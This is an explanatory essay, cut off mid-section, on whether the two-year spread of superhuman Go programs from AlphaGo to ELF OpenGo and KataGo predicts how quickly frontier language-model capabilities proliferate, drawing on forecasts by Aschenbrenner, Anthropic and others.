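# Whether the spread of superhuman Go predicts how fast frontier AI capabilities proliferate

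## How superhuman Go spread, and what proliferation means

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, by four games to one. By the spring of 2018 Facebook, the Chinese company Tencent and others also had programs that beat top professionals, and Facebook had put its program online for anyone to download.

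That history may be a precedent for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and proliferation means the spread of a capability from its first developer to others who can build, hold or run it themselves. If superhuman Go took about two years to spread, the abilities of frontier language models might reach other developers on a similar schedule. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how Go programs learn and partly on what AlphaGo's followers achieved.

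### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points where the lines of a 19 by 19 grid cross. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the game ends when both players pass. Whoever occupies or surrounds more of the board wins, after White receives a bonus, usually 7.5 points, for moving second.

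Go's rules are short, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170 and the possible moves per turn at roughly 250. Chess programs handled a smaller version of this problem by searching many moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with formulas that experts wrote by hand. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov that way in 1997. Nobody could write a good enough formula for Go, because a stone's value depends on the whole board. From 2006, Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which in its early form judged a position by playing out many random continuations. They reached strong amateur level and stayed there for years. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that when AlphaGo arrived, experts in computer games expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

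AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training on examples. AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its value network learned to predict the winner from a given position. The search used the policy network to choose which moves to explore and the value network to evaluate the positions they led to.

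### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes its method in full, and most of the later programs follow it.

A single network f takes a board position s and returns (p, v) = f(s), where p is a list giving each legal move a probability and v is an estimate of who will win. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

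To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a tree of possible continuations, taking the move with the highest Q + U at every step. Q is the average win estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and smaller for moves the search has already tried often. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that estimate to update the averages for all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the number of visits to each move gives new move probabilities, π. Because π comes from looking ahead, it usually favours much stronger moves than p does.

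The program plays both sides of a whole game like this, and the rules of Go settle the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term falls as the win estimate approaches the real result. The second falls as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The last keeps the weights small so that the network does not just memorise. The adjusted network then guides the next round of games. Its better guesses strengthen the search, which then gives the network better targets to learn from.

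After 36 hours of self-play, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

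AlphaZero, a more general form of the program that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), followed two months later. It won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

### The programs that followed

DeepMind had by then stopped competing. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world number one, in all three games of a match in Wuzhen, and Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that these contests were its last. The American Go E-Journal (2017) quoted DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver calling the match "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program", and reported that the company would release 50 of the program's games against itself. DeepMind published its methods but kept the code and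 trained networks private. None of the followers below has a recorded match against a DeepMind program, so every comparison with AlphaGo relies on human opponents or other software.

| Date | Program | Event | Shown superhuman? | Shown equal to a DeepMind version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Yes | – |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beats Ke Jie 3–0 and retires | Yes | – |
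| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | Paper: 100–0 against the 2016 version | Yes | – |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Preprint: 60–40 against three-day AlphaGo Zero | Yes | – |
| January 2018 | Fine Art (Tencent) | Beats Ke Jie after giving him two stones | Yes | No |
| April 2018 | Golaxy (China) | Beats Ke Jie after 28 wins in 30 games against top players | Yes | No, only its chairman's word |
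| May 2018 | ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | 14–0 against four top-30 professionals | Yes | No, "arguably comparable" |
| 2019 | KataGo (David Wu) | Beats ELF OpenGo's final network | Yes, by way of ELF OpenGo | No |
| By 2020 | Leela Zero (volunteers) | Late networks rate well above ELF OpenGo | Yes, by way of ELF OpenGo | No |

Fine Art has the earliest claim. Tencent started work on it in March 2016, the month of the Lee Sedol match, and Quartz described a design much like AlphaGo's, with a policy network and a value network. In November 2016 it split two online games with Ke Jie. After an update in February 2017 it beat him ten times in a row, and in March it won all eleven of its games at the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Japan. That May, Hassabis told reporters that Fine Art and the Japanese program DeepZenGo were around 9-dan, the highest professional rank, according to the American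 Go E-Journal. Ten online games against one man are thin evidence of superhuman strength. The games of January 2018 are much better evidence, because Fine Art gave its human opponents a two-stone handicap, a head start that an equally strong player could not make up. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* records that it won 30 of 34 such games against professionals.

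Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018) reports 28 wins for Golaxy, including one over Park Junghwan, then the world number one. It also reports a claim by Golaxy's chairman, Jin Xing, that the program could reach AlphaGo's level from fewer games. No published match supports this claim.

The evidence for ELF OpenGo is the most complete. Facebook's researchers began reproducing AlphaGo Zero in early 2018 and released both the code and the trained network on 2 May. That day, Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, announced that the program had beaten professionals 14–0. It had 50 seconds a move on one graphics processor, while the professionals had no time limit. The series ended at 20–0, against four opponents ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, call their program "arguably comparable"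 to DeepMind's networks of the same size, but they had no direct games between them to support the comparison.

It is harder to say when Leela Zero became superhuman. It was a public project in which volunteers lent their computers to repeat DeepMind's training, and in the spring of 2018 it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download. ELF OpenGo then beat it by 980 games to 18. Tian and colleagues still credit Leela Zero with superhuman skill, but they cite no games against professionals. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports tests in which Leela Zero's later networks, trained partly on games played by ELF OpenGo's networks, were much stronger than ELF OpenGo. Wu's own program, KataGo, had a modest lead over ELF OpenGo, winning between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches. Later KataGo networks were much stronger. *Can Go AIs be adversarially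 robust?* (2024) estimates that one from December 2023 reaches a rating of 3,951 with only 64 simulations a move, above the 3,877 that was then the highest rating any human had ever held.

A follower's program could beat every human alive and still lose almost every game to AlphaGo Zero. In DeepMind's own tests, the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had an Elo rating of 3,739, and the final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

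Ratings cannot easily replace the missing matches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the strength of a faithful copy of AlphaZero that ran only 800 simulations a move. They chained together its results against older programs whose human rank was known. Four such chains placed it around 300th in the world, around 100th, just short of the top player, and slightly above Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by luring it into one particular kind of blunder, even though human amateurs could beat that opponent. A Go program that is superhuman in the sense of beating the best people in ordinary play can therefore still have weaknesses that ordinary play does not expose.

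### How to measure the lag

The lag is the time between the first system reaching a level of ability and the first follower reaching the same level. It can't be measured until a level is chosen, and in the Go record the lag is quite different for different levels.

If the level is beating the best professionals, the count starts in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Fine Art reached that level about a year later if its online wins over Ke Jie are enough, or 22 months later if only the handicap games count. ELF OpenGo, released a little over two years after the Lee Sedol match, was the first program at this level that anyone could download and that had proved itself against professionals. If the level is instead that of the final AlphaGo Zero, the count starts in October 2017, and no event on record clearly shows another program reaching it.

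ELF OpenGo came out six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. That interval measures how quickly a capable team could turn a published method into a superhuman program. It is a poor substitute for the full lag from the first superhuman program, because it leaves out the time DeepMind needed to develop the simpler method. ELF OpenGo can therefore be cited accurately as evidence of a six-month or a two-year delay, depending on the starting point.

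Publication dates add some error, because a developer may hold a system for months before showing it. It therefore helps to use the term "public frontier" when a comparison counts only released systems. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that runs to late 2022, estimates that OpenAI delayed its paper on the language model GPT-3 by four months and that DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher, a rival model, by nine.

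### What spreads, and by which routes

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training shifts it towards the attempts that earn a reward, much as AlphaGo Zero shifted towards winning moves. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

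Other people may become able to build such a system, obtain its weights, or only use it, and these can happen at different times, as they did with GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and let outsiders use it through an online service, but kept the weights. DeepMind had built a better model within seven months. Outside researchers could not obtain the weights of an equally good model until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. Rethink Priorities judged that in those first two years, only companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one, had built a model of this class. It estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model on their own equipment once OPT-175B and a similar open model, BLOOM, were out.

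The same split existed in Go. In April 2018 Fine Art became the Chinese national team's official training program, so the players could use a superhuman program that Tencent had built. About a week later, Facebook released ELF OpenGo's weights, and anyone with suitable hardware could have their own copy of a superhuman program. Building one from scratch still took a large amount of computing.

Capabilities spread in several ways. The most direct is publishing the weights, as Facebook did with ELF OpenGo. Another is replication, which means independently training a system of comparable strength from a published or guessed method. Facebook built ELF OpenGo this way. Rethink Priorities uses a stricter test of replication for language models, requiring an identical architecture and scores within 2% of the original. A developer can also make small improvements to published work and match or surpass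 it. Wu did this with KataGo, keeping AlphaZero's basic loop but changing many details of the training. Golaxy is hard to classify because Wu knew of no published account of its methods.

Rethink Priorities thinks independent discovery, where two groups arrive at the same idea separately, played little part in the spread of models like GPT-3. It guesses that without the published papers, another developer would have needed about six more months to develop a similar model, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. The study sets aside leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have mattered up to then.

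Imitation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In language models, this is commonly called distillation. Imitation has been easy in Go since developers began publishing games played by superhuman programs. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2020) describes a university course in which master's students trained small networks on 500,000 self-play games from ELF OpenGo. The students did not have to repeat the self-play.

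## The view that Go shows how fast AI capabilities spread

People who expect frontier AI to spread quickly can point out that superhuman Go spread in about two years. If language models follow the same schedule, a leading developer will be the only one with a new capability for about two years at most. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands will have no longer than that to prepare.

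The dates from Go are weak evidence about other AI capabilities unless the causes behind them also operate elsewhere. Those who treat Go as typical can name four such causes: a successful demonstration removes most of the doubt that something is possible, methods leak or get published, costs fall, and many actors want the result.

### Why a first success helps the followers

Before March 2016, a company considering building a superhuman Go program had to allow for a high chance of failure, since experts thought one was another ten years away. Afterwards, it knew that combining neural networks with tree search could work. This knowledge also helps with debugging. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), host Dwarkesh Patel recalls OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever explaining that a strong belief in an idea helps a researcher tell a bug in the code from a flaw in the idea. A team copying a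 proven method can have that confidence from the start, so it has good reason to keep looking for a bug when its training run fails.

Go also fits the claims about methods and costs. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in full, and six and a half months later Facebook had a superhuman program, ELF OpenGo. KataGo then needed roughly a fiftieth of the computing that ELF OpenGo had used.

The best-known argument from Go about demand comes from Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Chinese venture-capital fund. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he called AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie in May 2017 China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race. The Star Tribune noted in its review of the book that China announced plans to dominate AI by 2030 within months of the match. The order of events doesn't show that the match caused the plan, and companies had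 started before either. Tencent began work on Fine Art 14 months before Ke Jie lost. Lee's argument concerns a surge of national effort, which would be a reason for capabilities to spread but is not an estimate of how long the spread takes.

### Proliferation as the default

Other writers expect the same without relying on Go. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and the writer Michael Bhaskar make the broadest argument. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), they argue that almost every foundational technology has followed the same course: "it gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates, far and wide."

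They attribute this to competition. Inventors, academics, entrepreneurs and political leaders each have their own reasons to compete, and no one can stop them all. For AI and synthetic biology, the book lists geopolitical rivalry, large financial rewards and an open research culture as the main incentives. A country or company that gave up such a technology would lose its benefits while its rivals carried on, so Suleyman and Bhaskar think a voluntary halt is unlikely.

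*An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (Suleyman, 2025) calls the alternative to this spread containment, defined as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. This can include preventing its proliferation in the first place. The excerpt's examples are mostly about losing control of how a technology is used. Thomas Edison wanted people to record their thoughts on the phonograph, but most wanted to play music. His inability to dictate how buyers used his machine has little to do with how soon a competitor could build one.

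Two summaries of the book present AlphaGo as an example of what AI can discover rather than how it spreads. SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave Part 2, Chapters 4-6 Summary & Analysis* places the AlphaGo story in chapter 4, after an account of DQN, an earlier DeepMind program that discovered a clever strategy in the Atari game *Breakout*. Prometheus Root's *The Coming Wave* describes AlphaGo as a program that found ways of playing that centuries of human mastery had missed. The book's opening chapter, which sets out the law of proliferation, covers DeepMind's founding and later breakthroughs without naming AlphaGo. The book illustrates proliferation with older technologies, including agriculture, bronze work, the printing press, the car and the smartphone, in the passages that esse (2025) copied out under the title *The Coming Wave(2023)*.

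Suleyman and Bhaskar apply the pattern to AI, so it would be fair to cite them for the view that frontier models will spread, but wrong to cite them for a two-year lag or for the claim that Go proves one. Their law uses the word "ultimately" and gives no timescale, and the technologies it is based on took from a few years to several millennia to spread worldwide. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the book's glossary defines a wave as the global diffusion of a generation of technology, which excludes any invention that stayed with its first owners.

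### The proliferation problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied the worry to language models and quantified it. Its contributors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote that regulators would face a "proliferation problem", in which rules can bind a handful of known developers but do little once a dangerous capability has reached criminals or hostile governments.

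In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse such a model than to build one. Anderljung and colleagues described three ways a model could reach these people: the developer releases the weights, someone steals them, or another developer reproduces the model. They wrote that others commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. They thought the technical barriers to reproduction were often low, because many of the most capable models used simple algorithms and freely available data.

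That estimate happens to be close to the Go record, but Go was not among the evidence. The paper's five examples were these:

| Original system | What followed | Time given | How the capability spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia; realistic faces) | Fake social media accounts with generated portraits | Immediate | Nvidia released the model |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind; protein structures) | OpenFold | About 2 years | Outside researchers reproduced it and released their version |
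| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher | About 7 months | DeepMind trained its own model |
| LLaMA (Meta; language model) | Copies on several websites | About 1 week | Users posted the weights against Meta's terms |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca | About 3 months | Stanford researchers trained LLaMA further on an OpenAI model's outputs |

Only OpenFold and Gopher resemble ELF OpenGo, because in each case another group trained its own system of comparable ability. StyleGAN and LLaMA spread as finished weights. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600, but the attempt alone does not show that Alpaca worked as well. The seven-month figure for Gopher covers only the time until the model was developed, and the public learned of it 19 months after GPT-3.

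Anderljung and colleagues warned that their examples were not necessarily typical. They had picked cases in which a capability did spread, so the list can't be used to judge how often followers tried and failed, or how long the slowest ones took. But the examples do show that language model capabilities were already spreading quickly in 2023, by several routes, which is more direct evidence about such models than anything in Go.

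### "Big Compute" and its rival

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, Edward Kembery asks what would happen to regulation if building a capable model stopped being expensive. He contrasts two sets of assumptions, which he calls paradigms.

Under the "Big Compute" paradigm, a model's abilities depend mainly on how much computing goes into it. Only a few rich companies can then build the most capable models, and they need data centres too large to hide. They also have no commercial reason to give away such expensive models. This makes regulation easier, because rules can apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The EU's AI Act and the American executive order then in force both used such thresholds.

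Under the "Proliferation" paradigm, dangerous abilities appear in models below the thresholds. Kembery groups the developments that could cause this under the acronym SHADOW: small models, hidden models unknown to regulators, augmented models that users improve after release, decentralised processes that do not need one large data centre, and open weights.

His case for small models rests on falling training costs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell by a factor of 44. For language models, he cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. He also cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a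 thousandfold in five years. He calculated that, on that trend, training a model in 2029 to equal the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car.

A thousandfold fall in cost over five years means that the cost halves about every six months. If the 8.4-month estimate holds for the whole period, better algorithms account for a fall of about 140-fold, and cheaper hardware has to account for the rest. Across the estimate's confidence interval, the algorithmic contribution ranges from about 25-fold to about 2,500-fold. Kembery acknowledged that progress might hit unknown ceilings, and that improvements at the frontier might make small models less attractive to invest in. He thought it likely that more actors would become able to build models with "sub-frontier capabilities". His prediction that a fixed level of ability would become cheap is compatible with a leader staying well ahead.

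Kembery also suggested that AI could speed up its own spread. If frontier models learned to do AI research, they might find more efficient algorithms, and others would then need less computing power to reach the same abilities. He called this a "slipstream effect". Two years later, an engineer tried something similar on a small scale with Go.

### A strong Go program for a few thousand dollars

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who had worked at Google and 1X Technologies, spent part of a sabbatical in 2026 building a Go program called AutoGo. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars "can now be done for a few thousand dollars of rented compute". The company Prime Intellect gave him about $10,000 of computing. He used roughly $4,000 of it on exploratory research and $3,000 on the final training run, and kept some of the rest to put the program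 online.

AI coding agents, models that write and run code with little supervision, did much of the work. Jang mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. His main purpose was to automate research. In *AutoGo*, the project's public code repository, he explains that it "is not really about Go" and tells users to ask Claude to run experiments instead of running the code themselves. In the interview he praised the agents for tuning settings, carrying out any experiment he described and writing up the results. They were much weaker at choosing the next experiment or recognising a dead end, and he often had to find the right question before Claude could track down a fault. One expert with agents replaced a team here, but this does not show that a beginner could do the same.

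Jang reports that his best AutoGo model won 77% of 104 games against what was then the latest stable KataGo network, played on the full 19 by 19 board in April 2026. It won 42 of 55 games as Black and 38 of 49 as White. With so few games, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Jang does not specify in his repository how many simulations each program ran per move, and a Go program's strength depends heavily on that number.

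How AutoGo became so strong matters more. The AutoGo website describes the program as "trained from self-play", which would make it a successor to AlphaGo Zero. Jang was more specific in the interview, saying that the version he put online learned by best-response training against KataGo's networks, a method that rewards the program for beating a fixed opponent. He was still checking whether he could train a strong program from random play. The repository's from-scratch experiment is dated 26 April, twenty days after the match with KataGo, so the winning network almost certainly came from best-response training. Jang could benefit from KataGo's weights without copying them into his own network, because he ran them as an opponent. In earlier experiments, he had also trained networks on games played by an expert program.

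A program trained this way may be good at beating KataGo without being equally good at Go. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's blunders. One of the researchers, an amateur, beat that opponent by 65.5 and 36.5 points in the two games on *Human games*, a page from the same project. AutoGo is probably a much better all-round player, since Jang built it on AlphaGo's general design. But because AutoGo trained against KataGo, a match between them can't show how good it is at Go in general, whereas games against professionals or an unrelated program would.

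### What Jang infers, and what AutoGo can't measure

Jang does apply the lesson of Go to large language models (LLMs). Asked whether DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero badly, he replied that the computing needed to be first is "always much larger than the compute it takes to catch up". He added, "It's the same story playing out in LLMs". Elsewhere in the interview he said that "things always get easier to do over time".

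He gave several reasons. The first team has no strong program to train against, and it cares more about getting a result than about using computing efficiently. Later teams can use distillation and other shortcuts, and they have better chips. By his estimate, each of Nvidia's recent desktop processors can do the work of two of those that trained KataGo.

AutoGo supports this claim about cost reasonably well, but less well for anyone trying to catch a leader who keeps everything private. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero's network, so Facebook had to train ELF OpenGo from random play in 2018. Jang could take the shortcut in 2026 because David Wu and his collaborators had made KataGo free to download. A follower in language models who cannot get the leader's weights needs another way to learn from the leader, such as buying access to its outputs.

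AutoGo adds almost no evidence about speed. It came ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and seven years after Wu first published KataGo's methods. ELF OpenGo took only about two years, so the ten-year gap doesn't show how long it takes to copy a strong Go program. Jang noticed that no major open-source rival to KataGo had appeared since 2020, and a likely reason is that people who wanted a superhuman Go program already had a free one. His project shows what a strong Go program cost in 2026, but not when the cost first fell that low. The evidence that Go capabilities spread quickly still comes from Fine Art, Golaxy and ELF OpenGo, which were made by well-funded organisations, including Facebook, one of the richest companies in the world.

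## The view that Go was unusually easy to copy

A sceptic can accept the whole Go record and still deny that it gives a timetable for frontier language models. The argument has four steps:

1. If two followers have the same money, staff and motivation, the one copying the harder system takes longer.
2. Go had a perfect simulator, an unambiguous win signal, a small network, a short published recipe, and training that became cheap once the method was known. Each of these made AlphaGo Zero easier to copy.
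3. Frontier language models lack most of these features.
4. Frontier language models should therefore take longer to copy than superhuman Go did, so the Go record gives the shortest lag to expect and not the likely one.

The size of this lower bound depends on where the count starts. It is about two years if counted from the Lee Sedol match, but DeepMind broke that bound by building Gopher seven months after GPT-3. The bound falls to six and a half months if counted from the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Gopher only just satisfies it. The sceptic's case is safer with the shorter figure, but a government told only "at least six months" learns little about how long it has.

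### How each feature helps a follower

The rules of Go are enough to write a simulator, a program that computes exactly what follows from an action. A developer trying to catch up can use one to generate as many training games as its computers allow. Facebook needed no data from DeepMind to train ELF OpenGo. A company copying a chatbot can't produce real conversations or the results of real projects this way. If the leader has collected such data, its rivals have to collect their own, buy it or find a substitute.

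The simulator also makes tree search possible, which gives the follower's network much more detailed feedback. Jang stressed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the network usually gets a better move to learn from at every turn, even in a game the program loses. A language model attempting a long task may get feedback only once, at the end. The training method must then identify which of 100,000 or more tokens (fragments of text) led to the right answer. Jang doubts that AlphaGo's search formula suits language, because it relies on counting how often the search has tried each option, and in language the search would almost never try the same continuation twice. He does not rule out that another kind of search will work.

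A computer can determine who won a game of Go without a human judge, although programmers had to choose the rules carefully to make this possible. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead. Go programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone as alive until it is captured, so a computer can find the winner by counting. This gives a follower a training reward that requires no human judgments and a quick way to check whether a change to its program helped. Many uses of language models, such as giving advice, have no such test. Developers pay people to compare answers, or train another model to imitate those people's judgments, and a follower has to build up its own supply of judgments. But some language tasks are closer to Go than others. Jang contrasts mathematics, where a solver can go back and see which lines of reasoning look promising, with a business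 negotiation.

A small network makes experiments faster and lets more people take part. ELF OpenGo beat professionals while running on one graphics processor, and volunteers could contribute to Leela Zero with their own computers. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than four times what an 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chip can hold. A team copying such a model has to split it across many chips and coordinate them, which takes different skills from understanding how the model learns.

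A published recipe saves the follower from repeating the leader's failed experiments. AlphaGo Zero's training objective fits on one line, and the paper explains the rest of the method. Early language models also had a short, public recipe, which was to train a Transformer, the standard network design for language, on as much internet text as possible. Go and language models therefore differed in how public their recipes were only after the leading companies stopped publishing their methods.

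When training is cheap, followers who could not have afforded the first attempt can copy the result, and any follower can try again after a failed run. AlphaGo Zero was expensive. Patel described it as a "huge aberration" that used far more computing than any other AI model of its time. Later programs such as KataGo cost less to train. For language models, Rethink Priorities found that the cost of computing was the main barrier to copying GPT-3.

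These five features overlap, so the argument is weaker than the length of the list suggests. The simulator and the win signal both come from Go's rules, and the small network is one reason training became cheap. That leaves three broad differences: clear rules, size and publication. Of the three, the leading companies have the most control over publication, and the best-known forecast of a growing lag depends on it.

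### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, that the next couple of years would bring "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models. In *Lock Down the Labs*, one of the essays, he wrote that the leading AI companies had stopped publishing their advances and that nearly all progress in frontier algorithms now happened inside them. Open-source projects had kept up until then because the basic recipe was public.

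He thought that secrets would matter more because developers were running out of text. He noted in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public collection of web pages held only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating text helps for a while, but in research he cited, the benefit fell to almost nothing after 16 passes. Developers would need new training methods to keep improving their models, and any lab that found one could pull ahead of the others.

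Aschenbrenner used AlphaGo as an example of what such a method could achieve. He credited its self-play, rather than its earlier training on human games, with making it superhuman. He called finding an equivalent for language models "a key research problem" and thought the leading labs would probably solve it.

Aschenbrenner used AlphaGo to show how valuable a new method could be, but he did not discuss how quickly AlphaGo's own method spread. Facebook needed only months to turn the AlphaGo Zero paper into a superhuman program. That history is awkward for his forecast, which requires the language-model equivalent to stay secret. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, published online by AI Frontiers, similarly argues that one country can break away only if there is a breakthrough it can defend.

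Aschenbrenner did not expect secrecy to hold without a large effort. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that someone could pass on many of them in a short conversation. He also described a Google employee who, according to the indictment, copied the company's files into Apple's Notes app, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Unless security improved, he expected the key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he added that China could then match American capabilities. He therefore predicted a growing lag only if the labs protected their secrets.

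### What the forecast implies for the lag

Aschenbrenner measured the leaders' future advantage in computing: their secrets would be worth 10 times as much computing as their rivals had, or 100 times, or more. His own trends make it possible to convert this into time. He estimated that the computing used to train frontier models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. That is roughly a threefold gain from each, or tenfold from the two together. If A is the leader's advantage and g is the number of orders of magnitude that a follower gains each year, then

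lag = log₁₀(A) / g

A follower that keeps up with both trends has g = 1. A tenfold advantage then means a lag of one year, and a hundredfold advantage means two. If the follower can't get more computing and improves only its algorithms, g is 0.5 and the lags double to two and four years. Aschenbrenner also guessed that American export controls on chips made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs. If that left them with a third of the computing, their lag would grow by about six months at g = 1.

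If the forecast is right and the labs kept their secrets, the best open models should have been at least a year behind the best closed ones by mid-2026, and that lag should have grown since June 2024. The gaps between the leading labs should have widened too. A lag that stayed at one year would fit a tenfold advantage but not the predicted divergence.

A short lag would count against Aschenbrenner's forecast if followers had worked out the methods themselves or learned enough from the leader's public models, because keeping the secrets would not have protected the lead. It would not refute the forecast if followers had stolen the secrets, since he allowed for that.

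One early critic thought Aschenbrenner's forecast was already failing. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a 2025 LessWrong post about forecasts that leave out open-source AI, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models were about one year behind. A tenfold advantage implies the same lag, so the figure alone does not refute Aschenbrenner. The post's claim that the gap seemed to be closing is a better objection, because he had predicted that it would grow. A commenter added that other developers had copied reasoning training within a few months. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write out long working before it answers. It is a strong candidate for the equivalent of self-play that Aschenbrenner expected to become a lasting advantage.

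Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a more recent version of the divergence view, relies more on computing power than on secrecy. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms, and use its strongest models to help build the next ones. The lag could grow even if the methods leaked, because followers would lack the computing power to use them fully. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026. It thought the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened export controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs. Anthropic competes with those labs and would benefit from both policies, so its estimate needs support from sources with less at stake.

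### What Go lacked

In the first step, the sceptic wrongly assumes that followers have the same money, staff and motivation in both cases. DeepMind could retire AlphaGo after the Ke Jie match because it had no Go business to protect, and few companies had a commercial reason to spend heavily on catching up. Language models have a large industry, paying customers and public interfaces, all of which can help followers.

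In a large industry, researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. The story is second-hand, but such recruitment can spread unpublished methods.

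Customers give followers a reason to catch up and the money to do it, but they also pay the leader, often more. Anthropic counts revenue and access to capital among the American labs' advantages over Chinese ones. The market may therefore help a rich rival catch up while a poorer one falls further behind.

Developers trying to catch up with a leading language model can get training data through its public interface, a source that AlphaGo's followers never had. DeepMind released 50 of AlphaGo's games against itself, but outsiders could not give the program their own positions and record its moves. A company that sells access to a language model lets customers ask it almost anything, and a rival can train its own model on the answers. Anthropic says this is one reason Chinese labs have stayed close to the leaders, along with their talent and their use of loopholes in the export controls. A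 leading company can try to detect and block customers who do this, but it can't withdraw the interface without losing the income from it.

A frontier language model could therefore be harder to copy than AlphaGo Zero and still spread faster, if the developers trying to copy it have enough extra money and information.

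## The view that old capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

On a third view, Go is a fair guide to how a fixed ability spreads, but not to whether followers close the gap at the frontier. Because DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, the record shows how long followers took to reach a level DeepMind had already passed, but not whether they would have caught a leader that kept improving. This limit applies whether Go was typical or unusually easy to copy. People who hold this view expect many developers to match today's best language model within a few years, but expect the leader to have a much better one by then.

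Both expectations can have the same cause, which is that training keeps getting cheaper for everyone.

### The access effect and the performance effect

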